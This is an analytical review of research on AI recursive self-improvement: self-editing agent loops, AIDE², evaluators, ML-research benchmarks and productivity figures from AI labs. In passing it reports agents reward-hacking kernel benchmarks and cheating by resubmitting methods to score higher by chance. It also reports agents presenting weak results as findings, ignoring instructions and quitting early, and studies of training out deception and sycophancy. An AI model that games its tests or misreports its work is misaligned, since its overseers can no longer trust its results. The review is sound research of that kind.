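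Suppose agent A solves 12 of 20 tasks, and its two children solve 6 of 20 each. Agent B solves only 8, but its children solve 12 and 13. A's family has solved 24 of 60 tasks, or 40 per cent, and B's has solved 33 of 60, or 55 per cent. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would therefore favour B as the next parent, even though A itself solves more tasks. The choice is also partly random, so that families with few test results still get a chance.

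This weakens any inference from an agent's benchmark score to its ability to sustain a chain of better successors. A mediocre agent with well-organised code may be easier to build on than an excellent one whose code is full of special cases. However, an agent with successful descendants isn't necessarily good at improving code. B's children may have done well because B's code was easy to change or because B was good at changing it, and the measure doesn't distinguish between these.

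### Editing the procedure that makes the edits

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents can't change the human-written step that turns test logs into instructions. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes this step part of the code that agents can edit. Each hyperagent is a single program with one part that does the task and another that can modify the whole program, including the part that makes the modifications.

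This made little difference in coding. Hyperagents went from 8.4 to 26.7 per cent on the full Polyglot benchmark, a similar gain to the Darwin Gödel Machine's. It mattered more for tasks other than coding, because getting better at reviewing papers, for example, doesn't make an agent better at rewriting itself. Hyperagents went from zero to 71 per cent at predicting whether conferences had accepted papers, though the zero is misleading because the first agent didn't give its answers in the required format. The Darwin Gödel Machine stayed at zero until people customised its instructions for the task. It then reached 59 per cent, which was not significantly worse than the hyperagents' score.

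Zhang, Zhao and colleagues then tested whether hyperagents had become better at making improvements. They had hyperagents that had evolved on paper review and robotics produce agents for grading answers to olympiad mathematics problems, a task the hyperagents had never worked on. They kept the part that makes the changes fixed for 50 rounds, so the test measured only how good it already was. The evolved hyperagents produced substantial gains, while the original produced none in most runs. Based on a further comparison, the researchers attributed nearly all the benefit to the part that makes the changes. During the earlier runs, hyperagents had added features such as a memory of past attempts and a record of how each version performed.

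This is good evidence that an AI system can become a better improver by editing itself, and that the skill can carry over to a new task. But the original improver was deliberately primitive, and part of its failure was again getting the answer format wrong. Turning a very poor improver into a decent one is much easier than continuing to improve a good one. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say their results don't establish self-accelerating improvement.

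### AIDE²: seven improvements in eight days

Weco AI's AIDE² works on an agent that itself does AI research. Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026) reports that Weco announced the system in July 2026 as the first experimental evidence of recursive self-improvement. Srikanth and colleagues give a fuller, more careful account.

The agent being improved receives some code, a score to raise and a fixed budget in dollars, and tries one change after another. It began as a simplified version of an older Weco agent. A second agent, which Weco's engineers had developed over two years, rewrote the first agent's code. The second agent used Claude Opus 4.7, and the agents it rewrote used the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash.

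The loop graded each rewrite by running the new agent on three kinds of task: training machine-learning models, solving competition-style optimisation problems and building agent harnesses. The agent saw a public score while it worked, but the loop kept or rejected the rewrite based on a private grade on hidden data. This precaution was important because about a quarter of the graded rewrites that the loop rejected had beaten the current best on the public score.

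In eight days, the loop tried 99 rewrites and kept seven, the last at step 85. The best private grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the human-built agent's 0.749. Two further runs kept only two and four rewrites. Some of the rise could be luck, because the loop always keeps the highest grade, but Srikanth and colleagues also tested the agents on four benchmarks not used in the selection.

| Benchmark | Start | Step 47 | Step 85 | Human-built agent |
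|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (optimisation contests) | 1,536 | 1,713 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-Bench (percentile in machine-learning contests) | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench (improvement on research code) | 15.0% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| WeatherBench 2 (gain in forecasting skill) | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

The improvement over the starting agent is real. Compared with the human-built agent, the clearest gain is on ALE-Bench, where the human-built agent was no better than the starting one. The differences on MLE-Bench and FML-Bench are about the size of the measurement error, and WeatherBench 2 is a single task with three runs per agent. Most of the progress happened by step 47. After that, the only clear gain was on ALE-Bench, although the private grade kept rising.

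Many of the changes made better use of the budget. The starting agent put its whole history into every prompt, while the final agent used a short summary, so its prompts were 7 to 50 times shorter by the end of a run. The final agent also spread its attempts over five different strategies and did not always refine the current best solution. Another change repaired a scoring script that failed every test case whenever a single case failed. This repair could have raised the private grade without making the agent a better researcher, but it wouldn't affect the four outside benchmarks.

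A better harness can partly make up for a weaker model. Gemini 3 Flash, given a larger budget, scored 1,858 on ALE-Bench with the final harness, while the much stronger Claude Fable 5 scored 1,796 with the starting harness. Part of the gain may come from avoiding crashes, since 48 runs with the starting harness ended early when their prompts became too long. The new harness did not measurably improve Fable 5's results on MLE-Bench.

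Reward hacking fell as well. Srikanth and colleagues had the agents speed up kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips, and then used the kernels to train real models. They counted a case as reward hacking if less than half of the measured speed-up survived or the kernel crashed. The starting agent reward-hacked in 21 of 38 cases (55 per cent), the final agent in 12 (32 per cent) and the human-built agent in 15. Nobody selected for less reward hacking, and it isn't clear which rewrites caused the drop. The result does show that selection by score need not make reward hacking worse when the deciding score is hidden.

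#### The ignition test

None of this shows that the improved agent was better at improving agents, because the human-built agent did all the rewriting. Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran what they call an ignition test. They started each run from the agent produced at step 47. The human-built agent did the rewriting in three separate runs of 50 steps, and the step-47 agent did it in three more runs of the same length.

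| Agent doing the rewriting | Average final grade | Steps to get near it |
|---|---|---|
| Human-built | 0.782 | About 40 |
| From step 47 | 0.780 | About 20 |

On average, the self-improved agent reached that level in half the time but finished no higher. Srikanth and colleagues consider even the difference in speed inconclusive. Each side had three runs, and six runs can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways. So even if all three of the self-improved agent's runs had been faster than the other three, chance alone would produce that result one time in 20.

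The nearly equal final grades are hard to interpret. The original run also ended at 0.778, so something other than the rewriting agent, such as the tasks, the budget or the abilities of Gemini 3 Flash, may have stopped progress at about 0.78. If so, a better improver would reach the same limit sooner, and its advantage could appear only in its speed. But if the limit exists only because useful changes get harder to find, a much better improver should have gone past it, and this one didn't.

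The test also compares the step-47 agent with the human-built one, not with the starting agent it came from. That is the right comparison for deciding which agent should run the loop. Finding out whether five rounds of accepted changes made the agent a better improver would take a third set of runs, with the starting agent doing the rewriting. The test does show that a loop can produce an agent roughly as good at improving agents as one that took engineers two years to build, which is impressive. It doesn't show the feedback that would make later rounds go faster than earlier ones.

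### When the evaluator stops telling agents apart

A loop can also stall because its test can't detect further progress, as happened in Avida once programs could perform all nine rewarded functions. This problem starts well before an agent reaches the maximum score. Suppose a change raises an agent's true success rate from 90 to 92 per cent. On a test with 50 tasks, the better version would score higher only a little more than half the time, and lower about three times in ten. The loop would discard many real improvements and keep many harmful changes. Improvement slows or stalls once an agent has learned everything that a fixed test can distinguish, according to the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026).

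Researchers could make the test harder as the agent improves. But the University of Cambridge's *Who evaluates the evaluator* (2026) points out that "improvement" is meaningful only when measured against a fixed target. If the evaluator can change freely, its standards might drop, and scores would rise even if the agent got no better.

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that builds on the Huxley-Gödel Machine and lets the evaluator change. The system divides the search into periods, and during each period one frozen evaluator grades all the agents. Meanwhile, the system develops rival evaluators and tests them on a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as code changes that people had accepted or rejected. At the end of the period, a rival replaces the current evaluator only if it does better on these examples. The system then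 deletes all the results that depended on the old evaluator, because grades from different evaluators aren't comparable.

In a coding experiment, Iacob and colleagues searched for better agents using an evolving code reviewer alongside the benchmark's fixed tests. The best agent solved 82.1 per cent of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0 per cent for the best agent from a search that used only the fixed tests. The two searches had made similar progress at equal cost, but after that the search with only fixed tests found no better agent, while the other kept improving.

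The results are weaker where no objective test exists. Agents that write scientific papers nearly doubled their acceptance rate, from 21.8 to 40.5 per cent, but four AI reviewers judged the papers, and one of them came from the same system as the agents. For mathematical proofs, the best agent scored 4.33 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.07 for a human-designed system. Without the grader from the agent's own system, the agent scored 4.03 and the human-designed system scored 4.08.

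Changing the evaluator therefore seems to postpone a plateau. The loop still depends on human judgement, because it uses the fixed examples to choose between evaluators. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that such examples may limit how good the evaluators can get. To get past this limit, they also reward new evaluators for rejecting work that the previous evaluator had accepted. This corrected a known bias in the reviewer from the fixed search, which had accepted AI-written papers up to 1.9 times as often as human ones. But the rejected work isn't always bad, so the rule can also reward mistaken rejections.

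### What a rewritten harness can reach

Even with a perfect evaluator, an agent can only make the changes within its reach. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues ask what happens if that set of possible changes stays fixed. Suppose the quality of the agent's work starts at V₀ and nothing within reach is better than B. If round t brings a gain of ηₜ, then

η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ B − V₀.

An agent that starts at 0.6 with a limit of 1 can make at most eight gains of 0.05. If the rounds continue forever under that limit, the gains must shrink towards zero. They can stay above some minimum size forever only if the limit keeps rising, which requires the set of reachable changes to keep growing. A growing set isn't enough on its own, since each addition may bring less than the last.

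An agent can gain new abilities without any change to its model. For instance, it might write a script that tests one part of a program in isolation, then use it to attempt repairs it previously couldn't check. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues therefore expect that progress with a frozen model will eventually hit a ceiling, but won't necessarily slow steadily before then. They propose testing this by keeping the model fixed while researchers add new abilities to the harness one at a time, but they haven't run the experiment.

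The inequality holds for any score with a maximum, and every benchmark has one, so a flattening benchmark curve doesn't show that an agent has run out of reachable changes. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues found that changes to code got smaller over the course of 401 development sessions with AI, but they found the same pattern in sessions from before AI tools existed.

Adding more agents of the same kind doesn't help much either. A system that picks the best answer from several agents can't do better than the best of those answers, and a vote among similar agents fails wherever most of them share a weakness. When Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues ran 30 agents on 55 software problems, more than half of the agents failed on each of 23 problems. These agents used two models from one company with slightly different instructions, so a more varied group might do better. Still, a below-human system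 can't count on making up for a missing ability by running many copies of itself.

### The cost of checking

Loops like these put most of their effort into testing. In *The RSI Tax*, Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) measured this for agents that tried to improve while working through a series of software and terminal tasks. They counted the tokens (small pieces of text that models read and write) used for self-improvement, and called this total the RSI tax. For three methods that search for better harnesses or skills, 75, 78 and 94 per cent of the tax went to testing. In every setting, the agents used more tokens on self-improvement than on the tasks themselves. One method used 497 million tokens to retest versions it already had, compared with 182 million to do the 89 tasks.

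Zhang, Li and Wang also tried a much simpler method, in which the agent revised a short note about what had gone wrong after every four tasks, without testing whether the new note was better. This matched or beat the accuracy of all three methods with 66 to 71 per cent fewer tokens in total. The comparison is a little unfair to the more elaborate methods, because a better harness can be worth the extra tokens if people use it for thousands of tasks, and these series had at most 89. But it shows that a loop can keep improving an agent and still be less efficient than a simpler method.

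When tests are expensive, it can be worth paying more for an improver whose proposals succeed more often. Suppose testing a change costs $9 and proposing it costs $1. If the loop keeps one change in 14, as AIDE² did, each kept change costs $140. An improver that costs $5 per proposal but succeeds twice as often reduces that to $98. Srikanth and colleagues used their more expensive model to rewrite agents for essentially this reason.

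### The model underneath stays the same

The Darwin Gödel Machine, hyperagents and AIDE² rewrite their own code but leave the underlying language model unchanged. The model supplies most of the understanding, and it is no more capable in the last round than in the first. These successive rewrites therefore show how much better people and agents can use a given model, but not what would happen if each generation also had a better model than the last.

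Improvements that one model makes to a harness can also help other models, but how much they help depends on the model. Zhang, Hu and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19 per cent of SWE-bench tasks in the simple starting harness, no more than its predecessor had. In the harness that the predecessor had evolved, it solved 59.5 per cent, compared with the predecessor's 50 per cent. The same evolved harness raised o3-mini's score only from 23 to 33 per cent.

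All these systems show that models below expert level can make several useful changes to their own code in a row if a reliable test is used to choose which ones to keep. But the model itself stays frozen, which limits how much the agents can improve by editing the code around it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest that a future version could rewrite its own training script and produce a new model. The agent would then have to do machine-learning research, where testing one change can require a whole training run.

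## Tests of AI agents on machine-learning research

Researchers have tested AI agents on several kinds of machine-learning research. In the most constrained tests, people choose the problem and supply the code and the scoring method, and the agent only has to find changes that raise the score. In the most open ones, the agent gets a question and has to work out how to answer it. Agents do far better on the constrained tests, so how far they could get in building a series of better successors depends on how much of that work is similarly constrained.

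### Tuning a small model

In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, let a coding agent spend two days trying to improve the training of a small language model, in a system he called autoresearch. As Kahn reports in *‘The Karpathy Loop’* (2026), the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped. Applied together to a larger model, they made training 11 per cent faster. gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) gives the training times as 2.02 hours before and 1.80 after.

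Only one in 35 experiments helped, and each successful change saved about 0.6 per cent on average. This was still worthwhile because each experiment took only about five minutes. The method also relied on the changes working in a model twice as deep as the one the agent had tuned, and changes found on small models often fail in larger ones. The agent was improving a much smaller model than the one it ran on, so the gains did not improve the agent itself.

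Critics said that Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML, an older family of methods that search automatically for good model designs and settings. He replied that those methods were far weaker, since his agent could write any code and learn from earlier experiments. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison that favours the critics. The agent's edits behaved like a search over settings, and two standard search algorithms with no built-in knowledge of machine learning did better. If so, a system needs very little competence to do this sort of tuning.

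In a second round, Karpathy told the agent to look for ideas in the code of the nanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible. Training time fell again, to 1.65 hours, and this time some of the gain came from changes to the model's architecture. People had worked on the speedrun since 2024 and had cut its record from 45 minutes to under three minutes by 2025. Kirgis and colleagues list a later experiment by the company Prime Intellect, whose agents reportedly beat the human baseline. Late entrants to such a contest can build on what earlier ones published, so the result shows that agents can improve on people's work, but not that they could have done that work themselves. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, cite work by METR for the view that agents are approaching expert researchers on cost in optimisation tasks like this.

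Agents used to stop making progress early. In RE-Bench, a set of seven research-engineering problems that METR introduced in 2024, the best agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 they scored about twice as high as the agents. Newer models keep improving for longer. When Jaffe and Sherburn gave models 40 hours of computing time, 21 per cent of GPT-5's runs still improved after hour 30, compared with 43 per cent of Claude Fable 5.1's.

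### Changing how a model learns

Chi and colleagues tested whether agents can improve a training algorithm. They consider this the most important skill for recursive self-improvement, because a better algorithm helps every later training run, including the one that produces the next agent. Their benchmark consists of ten research projects, each with a different method for training or modifying a model. A test works like this:

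1. The agent has four hours and one graphics chip (GPU) to rewrite the project's code. It can check its ideas against a quick, approximate score as often as it likes.
2. It hands over the code, without any weights it has trained.
3. The researchers run the code from scratch for up to 12 hours.
4. An evaluator that the agent could not access scores the resulting model.

A score of 0.1 means that the new code is as good as the original, and 1 means a perfect result. The average score across 290 attempts by six systems was 0.166. The best system, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250, about a sixth of the way from the original's score to a perfect one. In 124 attempts, the new code did worse than the original or produced no usable model.

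The scoring scale may make the agents look weaker than they are. A perfect score on one task would require predicting every word of a text with certainty, which no algorithm could do. No human experts took the test, so the low average doesn't show that the agents were worse than people.

Chi and colleagues could classify 263 of the agents' submissions by what they changed. Of these, 141 changed only training settings, such as the length of the run or the learning rate, and scored 0.126 on average. The other 122 changed how the model learns, for example through its objective, update rule or data, and scored 0.226 on average. Stronger systems made this second kind of change more often, so the changes themselves may not explain the whole difference.

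One task also inflates the averages. The original code trained a model to solve puzzles by trial and error, but some agents instead generated perfect solutions and trained the model to imitate them, which earned full marks. This method works only for problems that a program can already solve, so few later training runs could use it. Without that task, the averages are 0.182 and 0.128.

The share of submissions that changed the learning algorithm rose from 8 per cent at the lowest reasoning-effort setting to 64 per cent at the highest. Among the GPT-5.6 models, which ran at every setting, the average score rose from 0.094 to 0.204. Each model's weights were the same at every setting, so a single test at a low setting could easily make a model seem incapable of this work.

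Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, found a similar preference for established techniques in longer runs. They gave seven models three attempts at each of 36 tasks, with two to 12 hours per attempt. The tasks included training models, speeding up software and writing code for GPUs. AI judges assessed each model's best solution to each task and considered only three of the 252 novel. Li and colleagues describe current agents as engineering optimisers.

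Repeated attempts roughly halved the gap between the strongest and weakest models. On a scale from 0 to 1, their scores differed by 0.237 on average, but by only 0.122 when each model's best of three attempts counted. A weak model can narrow the gap this way as long as a reliable score identifies its best attempt.

In a chain of successors, each system would also inherit what earlier ones had learned. Li and colleagues found that experience from other tasks raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average by 0.093 but lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 0.017. Within a single task, earlier experience usually improved the next attempt, though it sometimes passed on a wrong conclusion or kept the agent near a mediocre solution.

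### Agents that fix another model's behaviour

Agents have beaten experts' ideas on problems for which people had already built good tests. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, studied ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, such as deception and telling users what they want to hear. For each one, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents looked for a way to train it out of a small open model. The agents had up to 48 hours, and each method could use about half an hour of training on one GPU. They could not train the small model on a stronger model's answers.

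The best methods reduced all ten behaviours, including on a test the agents had never seen, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 safety researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

The comparison is unfair, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the researchers had to submit their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents' winning method was the best of about 150. It does show that many quick tests can beat one well-informed guess. More surprisingly, 30 runs in which the agents started from one of the researchers' ideas did about as well as 30 in which they chose their own direction, so expert advice on where to start added little.

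The tests still relied on experts' judgement, because people had chosen the ten behaviours and three to five benchmarks for each. When the agents had only one benchmark to optimise, their improvements did not carry over to others. The agents tried to cheat in 39 of 1,601 attempts, including 26 in which they resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance.

Chen and colleagues also tested a single step in which a weaker system helps train a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scores two points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In about 60 hours, Sonnet tested more than 50 solutions. The best used about 2,400 examples and brought the early version of Opus to 65 per cent on a test of all ten behaviours. The released version, after Anthropic's full training, scores 72 per cent.

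So a weaker model can do useful work on a stronger successor. But the 65 per cent comes from the same test Sonnet was optimising for, and the early version of Opus had already received some training of this kind. Sonnet also improved Opus's behaviour but not its capabilities, and building the next successor would require more capability.

### Research questions without a score

Nobody had built such tests for the agents in a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who gave them the research questions from two unpublished papers. The researchers call this a shadow evaluation because each agent works on the same question as the paper's authors, one of whom then grades the result. Both papers had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when a model that works with tables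 receives data unlike its training data.

For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and access to rented GPUs to write a paper good enough for the conference. The graders gave one paper 2 out of 6 ("reject") and the other 1 ("strong reject").

The agents had started well. Both graders thought the first hypotheses were similar to their own early approaches, and each paper contained a minor finding of some interest. Things went wrong when the first ideas ran into trouble. Kirgis and colleagues identify five recurring failures:

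1. **Judging what good research requires.** The agents tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial data, then presented weak negative results as real findings.
2. **Responding creatively to criticism.** AI reviewers noticed many of the flaws that the human graders later raised. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.
3. **Backtracking.** The agent working on tables rejected six approaches within 14 hours. It never returned to look for a better one, and wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist.
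4. **Using resources.** Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. The one working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five.
5. **Following instructions.** Both papers exceeded the page limit, for example, although the agents had acknowledged their instructions at the start.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading, and they had already answered the same question in their own way. The human authors had spent months on their papers and used far more computing power. Kirgis and colleagues add that some members of their own team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, which may have influenced the study's design.

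The lack of time probably matters least, because the agents didn't use the time they had and the graders complained mainly about the choice of data and experiments. Biased graders might explain a narrow rejection, but these papers weren't close to acceptance. The agents' own AI reviewer also never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. That would be better evidence if the reviewer had also been tested on a good paper, since it may reject everything.

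GPT-5.6 Sol, working on the same question about tables in a different harness, failed in many of the same ways. It ran out of money in just over two days, having spent most of it trying out hypotheses, which left little for properly testing its best candidate. Kirgis and colleagues plan further tests with Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.

They also tried having a model improve the agents. After some pilot runs, Claude Fable 5 revised the harness to prevent the failures they had seen, but it put too much weight on single examples and changed rules throughout without fixing the main problems. AIDE² did get useful changes to a harness from a model, but it also used a hidden score to reject the bad ones.

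### Choosing between proposals

An agent that chooses its own research also has to recognise a promising project before anyone has tried it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests this with pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The test uses 92 pairs in which the researchers felt confident and the scores differed by at least two points. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would prefer the higher-scoring proposal 77 per cent of the time.

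The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 per cent of the time overall and 69 per cent of the time on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as chance. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with researchers.

With only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points, so even Fable 5's 60 per cent is hard to tell from guessing. Estimated human agreement was just 53 per cent before the researchers discussed their scores and Baig and colleagues filtered them for confidence, so experts evidently find many of these choices hard too. Nobody carried out the projects, so the test measures agreement with researchers, who might be wrong. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

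*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares models' proposals with what researchers later did. Six models read the literature of four research areas up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals. The models reached 18 per cent of the human level at matching the ideas published in those areas in 2026. They often found the right topics and methods but seldom the specific approaches. However, a good idea that nobody pursued counts as a miss, so the figure may understate how good the models' ideas are.

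### Does weak judgement stop a loop or waste its budget?

Weak judgement could make the best proposals much harder to find. Suppose that one of 128 proposals is the best, and a judge looks for it in a knockout contest with seven rounds of paired comparisons. If the judge is right in 77 per cent of comparisons, the best proposal wins 0.77⁷, or 16 per cent, of contests. If the judge is right in 60 per cent, the best proposal wins about 3 per cent. The weaker judge would have to try out the winners of nearly six times as many contests to find as many of the best proposals. The loop can still progress if experiments later reveal which proposals were good.

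Jaffe and Sherburn made a similar measurement for a narrower skill, choosing experiments once somebody has set the problem. In their eight tasks, the model or person being tested plans the experiments and interprets the results, while the same AI coder runs the experiments for all of them. They recruited 24 human experts and used the best expert attempt at each task as the baseline. A model's compute multiplier is the computing time that expert needed to reach a given score, divided by the computing time the model needed, so a model with a multiplier of 2 reaches the score in half the computing time.

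| Model | Compute multiplier | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.03–0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45–1.78 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.68 | 0.76–3.81 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15–4.37 |

Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 refused one of the tasks, so their figures come from the other seven. Opus 5.5 chose experiments better than the experts did, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The leading models' multiplier has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025. The best models may no longer be below human level at this part of research judgement.

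o1's multiplier of 0.07 means that an expert needed about three hours to reach the score that o1 reached in 40. This doesn't show that o1 would have reached the expert's final score in 570 hours, or that a weak model only needs more computing power. Older models often struggled to improve much on their first solution and spent the remaining time adjusting settings, so with a larger budget they would have kept adjusting settings.

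Jaffe and Sherburn also hid the scoring method in four of the tasks, so the models had to work out for themselves what counted as progress. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.06. With so few tasks, both drops could be due to chance, and the experts in the baseline still had the score. If the drops are real, hiding the score roughly halved the multipliers, but the models could still do the work. They built their own tests in almost every run. But people had still chosen the problem and described it clearly, so these tasks were much easier than the shadow evaluations.

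More computing power doesn't help an agent that decides too early that it has finished, as both Opus 4.8 agents did in the shadow evaluations, or one that mistakes chance variation for progress. The best human experts in Jaffe and Sherburn's tests first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored gains smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so if it ran a chain of successors, they could accumulate changes that only looked like improvements.

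A chain might also run out of known techniques. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the solutions that AI systems submitted, and none contained a component new to the literature. The human experts' solutions didn't either, so this result doesn't show that the models are worse than the experts. Forty hours on a single GPU may be too little time and compute for an invention. But if further progress eventually requires inventions (the high apples in the apple-picking model), these tests give no evidence that agents can make them.

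Cunningham and colleagues estimated that AI's effect on research is too small for self-sustaining acceleration, but they left out the effect of better choice of experiments, which could change the estimate. Jaffe and Sherburn add this effect and find that acceleration could be self-sustaining for most plausible values of the remaining inputs, provided that AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people. If people still receive a third of the spending, acceleration is self-sustaining only for the more favourable values, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30 per cent of spending. Their extrapolation, which they call naive, assumes that models' choice of experiments improves as quickly in large-scale research as in small tasks with fast, reliable scores. It also leaves out the choice of problems, and on TASTE even the best model judged proposals less well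 than researchers did.

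## Records from inside AI companies

AI companies' records of their own research cover work that benchmarks leave out, such as repairing a failed training run or deciding which model to train next. But a company buys computers, hires people and adopts better models all at once rather than testing each change separately, so its records show fairly clearly that progress has sped up, but the reasons are much less clear.

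Figures from Anthropic alone range from about 2 to 12.

| Increase | What increased | How Anthropic or METR obtained the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 12 times | Staff's speed at their own work with the best internal model, October 2026 | Emoji votes in the company's chat |
| 8 times | Code merged per engineer per day, from 2024 to spring 2026 | Records of merged code |
| 4 times | Research staff's output with Claude Mythos Preview, compared with no AI, March 2026 | Survey of 130 people |
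| 1.9 times | Speed at which benchmark scores rise, before and after October 2025 | Scores of public and internal models |

The figures for people's own work are much larger than the figure for better models, which is what matters in a chain of successors. We should expect this gap if AI speeds up only part of the work. If AI makes 60 per cent of the work 12 times as fast and doesn't change the rest, the whole job takes 0.4 + 0.6/12 = 0.45 of the original time, so it is only 2.2 times as fast. Anthropic has already seen this effect. Its engineers produce so much code with Claude that human review has become a bottleneck, and its staff have more new ideas than they can pursue.

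### Eight times as much code

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the lines of code it merged into production, counting only lines it can trace to Claude. Before February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic's leaders have publicly estimated 90 per cent or more, but they include scripts and experimental code. These figures don't measure how much the code contributed to better models.

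Output per engineer is more informative. It was flat from 2021 to 2024, then rose to eight times the 2024 level by the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic thinks this increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of output and not its quality.

Suppose research output is proportional to code^a · other work^(1−a), where a is the weight of coding. If researchers produce eight times as much code and still spend as much time on everything else, output rises by a factor of 8^a, which is 2.8 if coding has half the weight, 2 if it has a third, and 1.5 if it has a fifth. Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried several standard economic models and concluded that all of them imply researchers' output more than doubles (Kwa, 2026), but others at METR disagree.

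Kwa's conclusion depends on each line of code being as good and as concise as before, which is doubtful. People also use code for less valuable things when it is easier to write. For example, in April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic would hardly have paid somebody to do this, so the fixes were probably worth much less to it than four years of an engineer's work. In a discussion of Kwa's note, one reader replied that people can test more product ideas when code is easier to write, but that they find good ones about as often as before.

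### Asking people how much faster they are

The fourfold figure is the median answer Anthropic got when it asked 130 research staff how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, compared with having no AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower.

According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a literal fourfold gain would mean that Anthropic would be equally happy with its current AI or with having no AI but technical staff who worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. The post calls such a gain very unlikely.

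People can be wrong about whether AI helps them. In a trial with experienced developers in early 2025, METR found that tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI tools, although the developers believed the tools had made them faster. AI has improved a lot since then, so the 19 per cent is out of date, but the developers' mistake is still a good reason to distrust such impressions. METR (2026) calls surveys a useful complement to other evidence, but a flawed one, mainly because people have trouble answering complicated questions about quantities.

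A new trial would be better, but trials have become harder to run. METR started one in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. METR (2026) explains that many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. If the people who benefit most stay away, the trial underestimates the benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably changed who volunteered. It concluded that the data didn't reliably show AI's current effect.

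### Choosing the next step

Anthropic also records how well Claude does the work. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks reached 76 per cent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged whether each session had succeeded. Engineers chose which tasks to give Claude, so part of the increase could come from a change in the tasks.

One test comes closer to measuring research judgement. Anthropic looked through real research sessions from early 2026 and found 129 points where a researcher took a detour that turned out badly. It showed various Claude models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher suggested the better step. The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher 51 per cent of the time, and Claude Mythos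 Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026.

Anthropic had picked moments when its researchers chose badly, so this result doesn't show that Claude chooses better than they do. In a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher's next step was strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20 per cent of the time. If the two kinds of decision were equally common, a model that won 64 per cent of the first kind and 20 per cent of the second would win 42 per cent overall. It would win half only if about two-thirds of all decisions were of the first kind. Nobody carried out the models' suggestions, so some that looked better in hindsight might have failed.

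The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is still useful evidence of improvement, since every model was tested on the same moments. But it covers only single steps within a project that somebody had already chosen. Anthropic says large gaps remain in choosing goals, in both engineering and research.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment is the most thorough attempt by outsiders to measure how all this affects the pace of progress. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They did not try the unreleased models themselves.

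The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fit the data about equally well.

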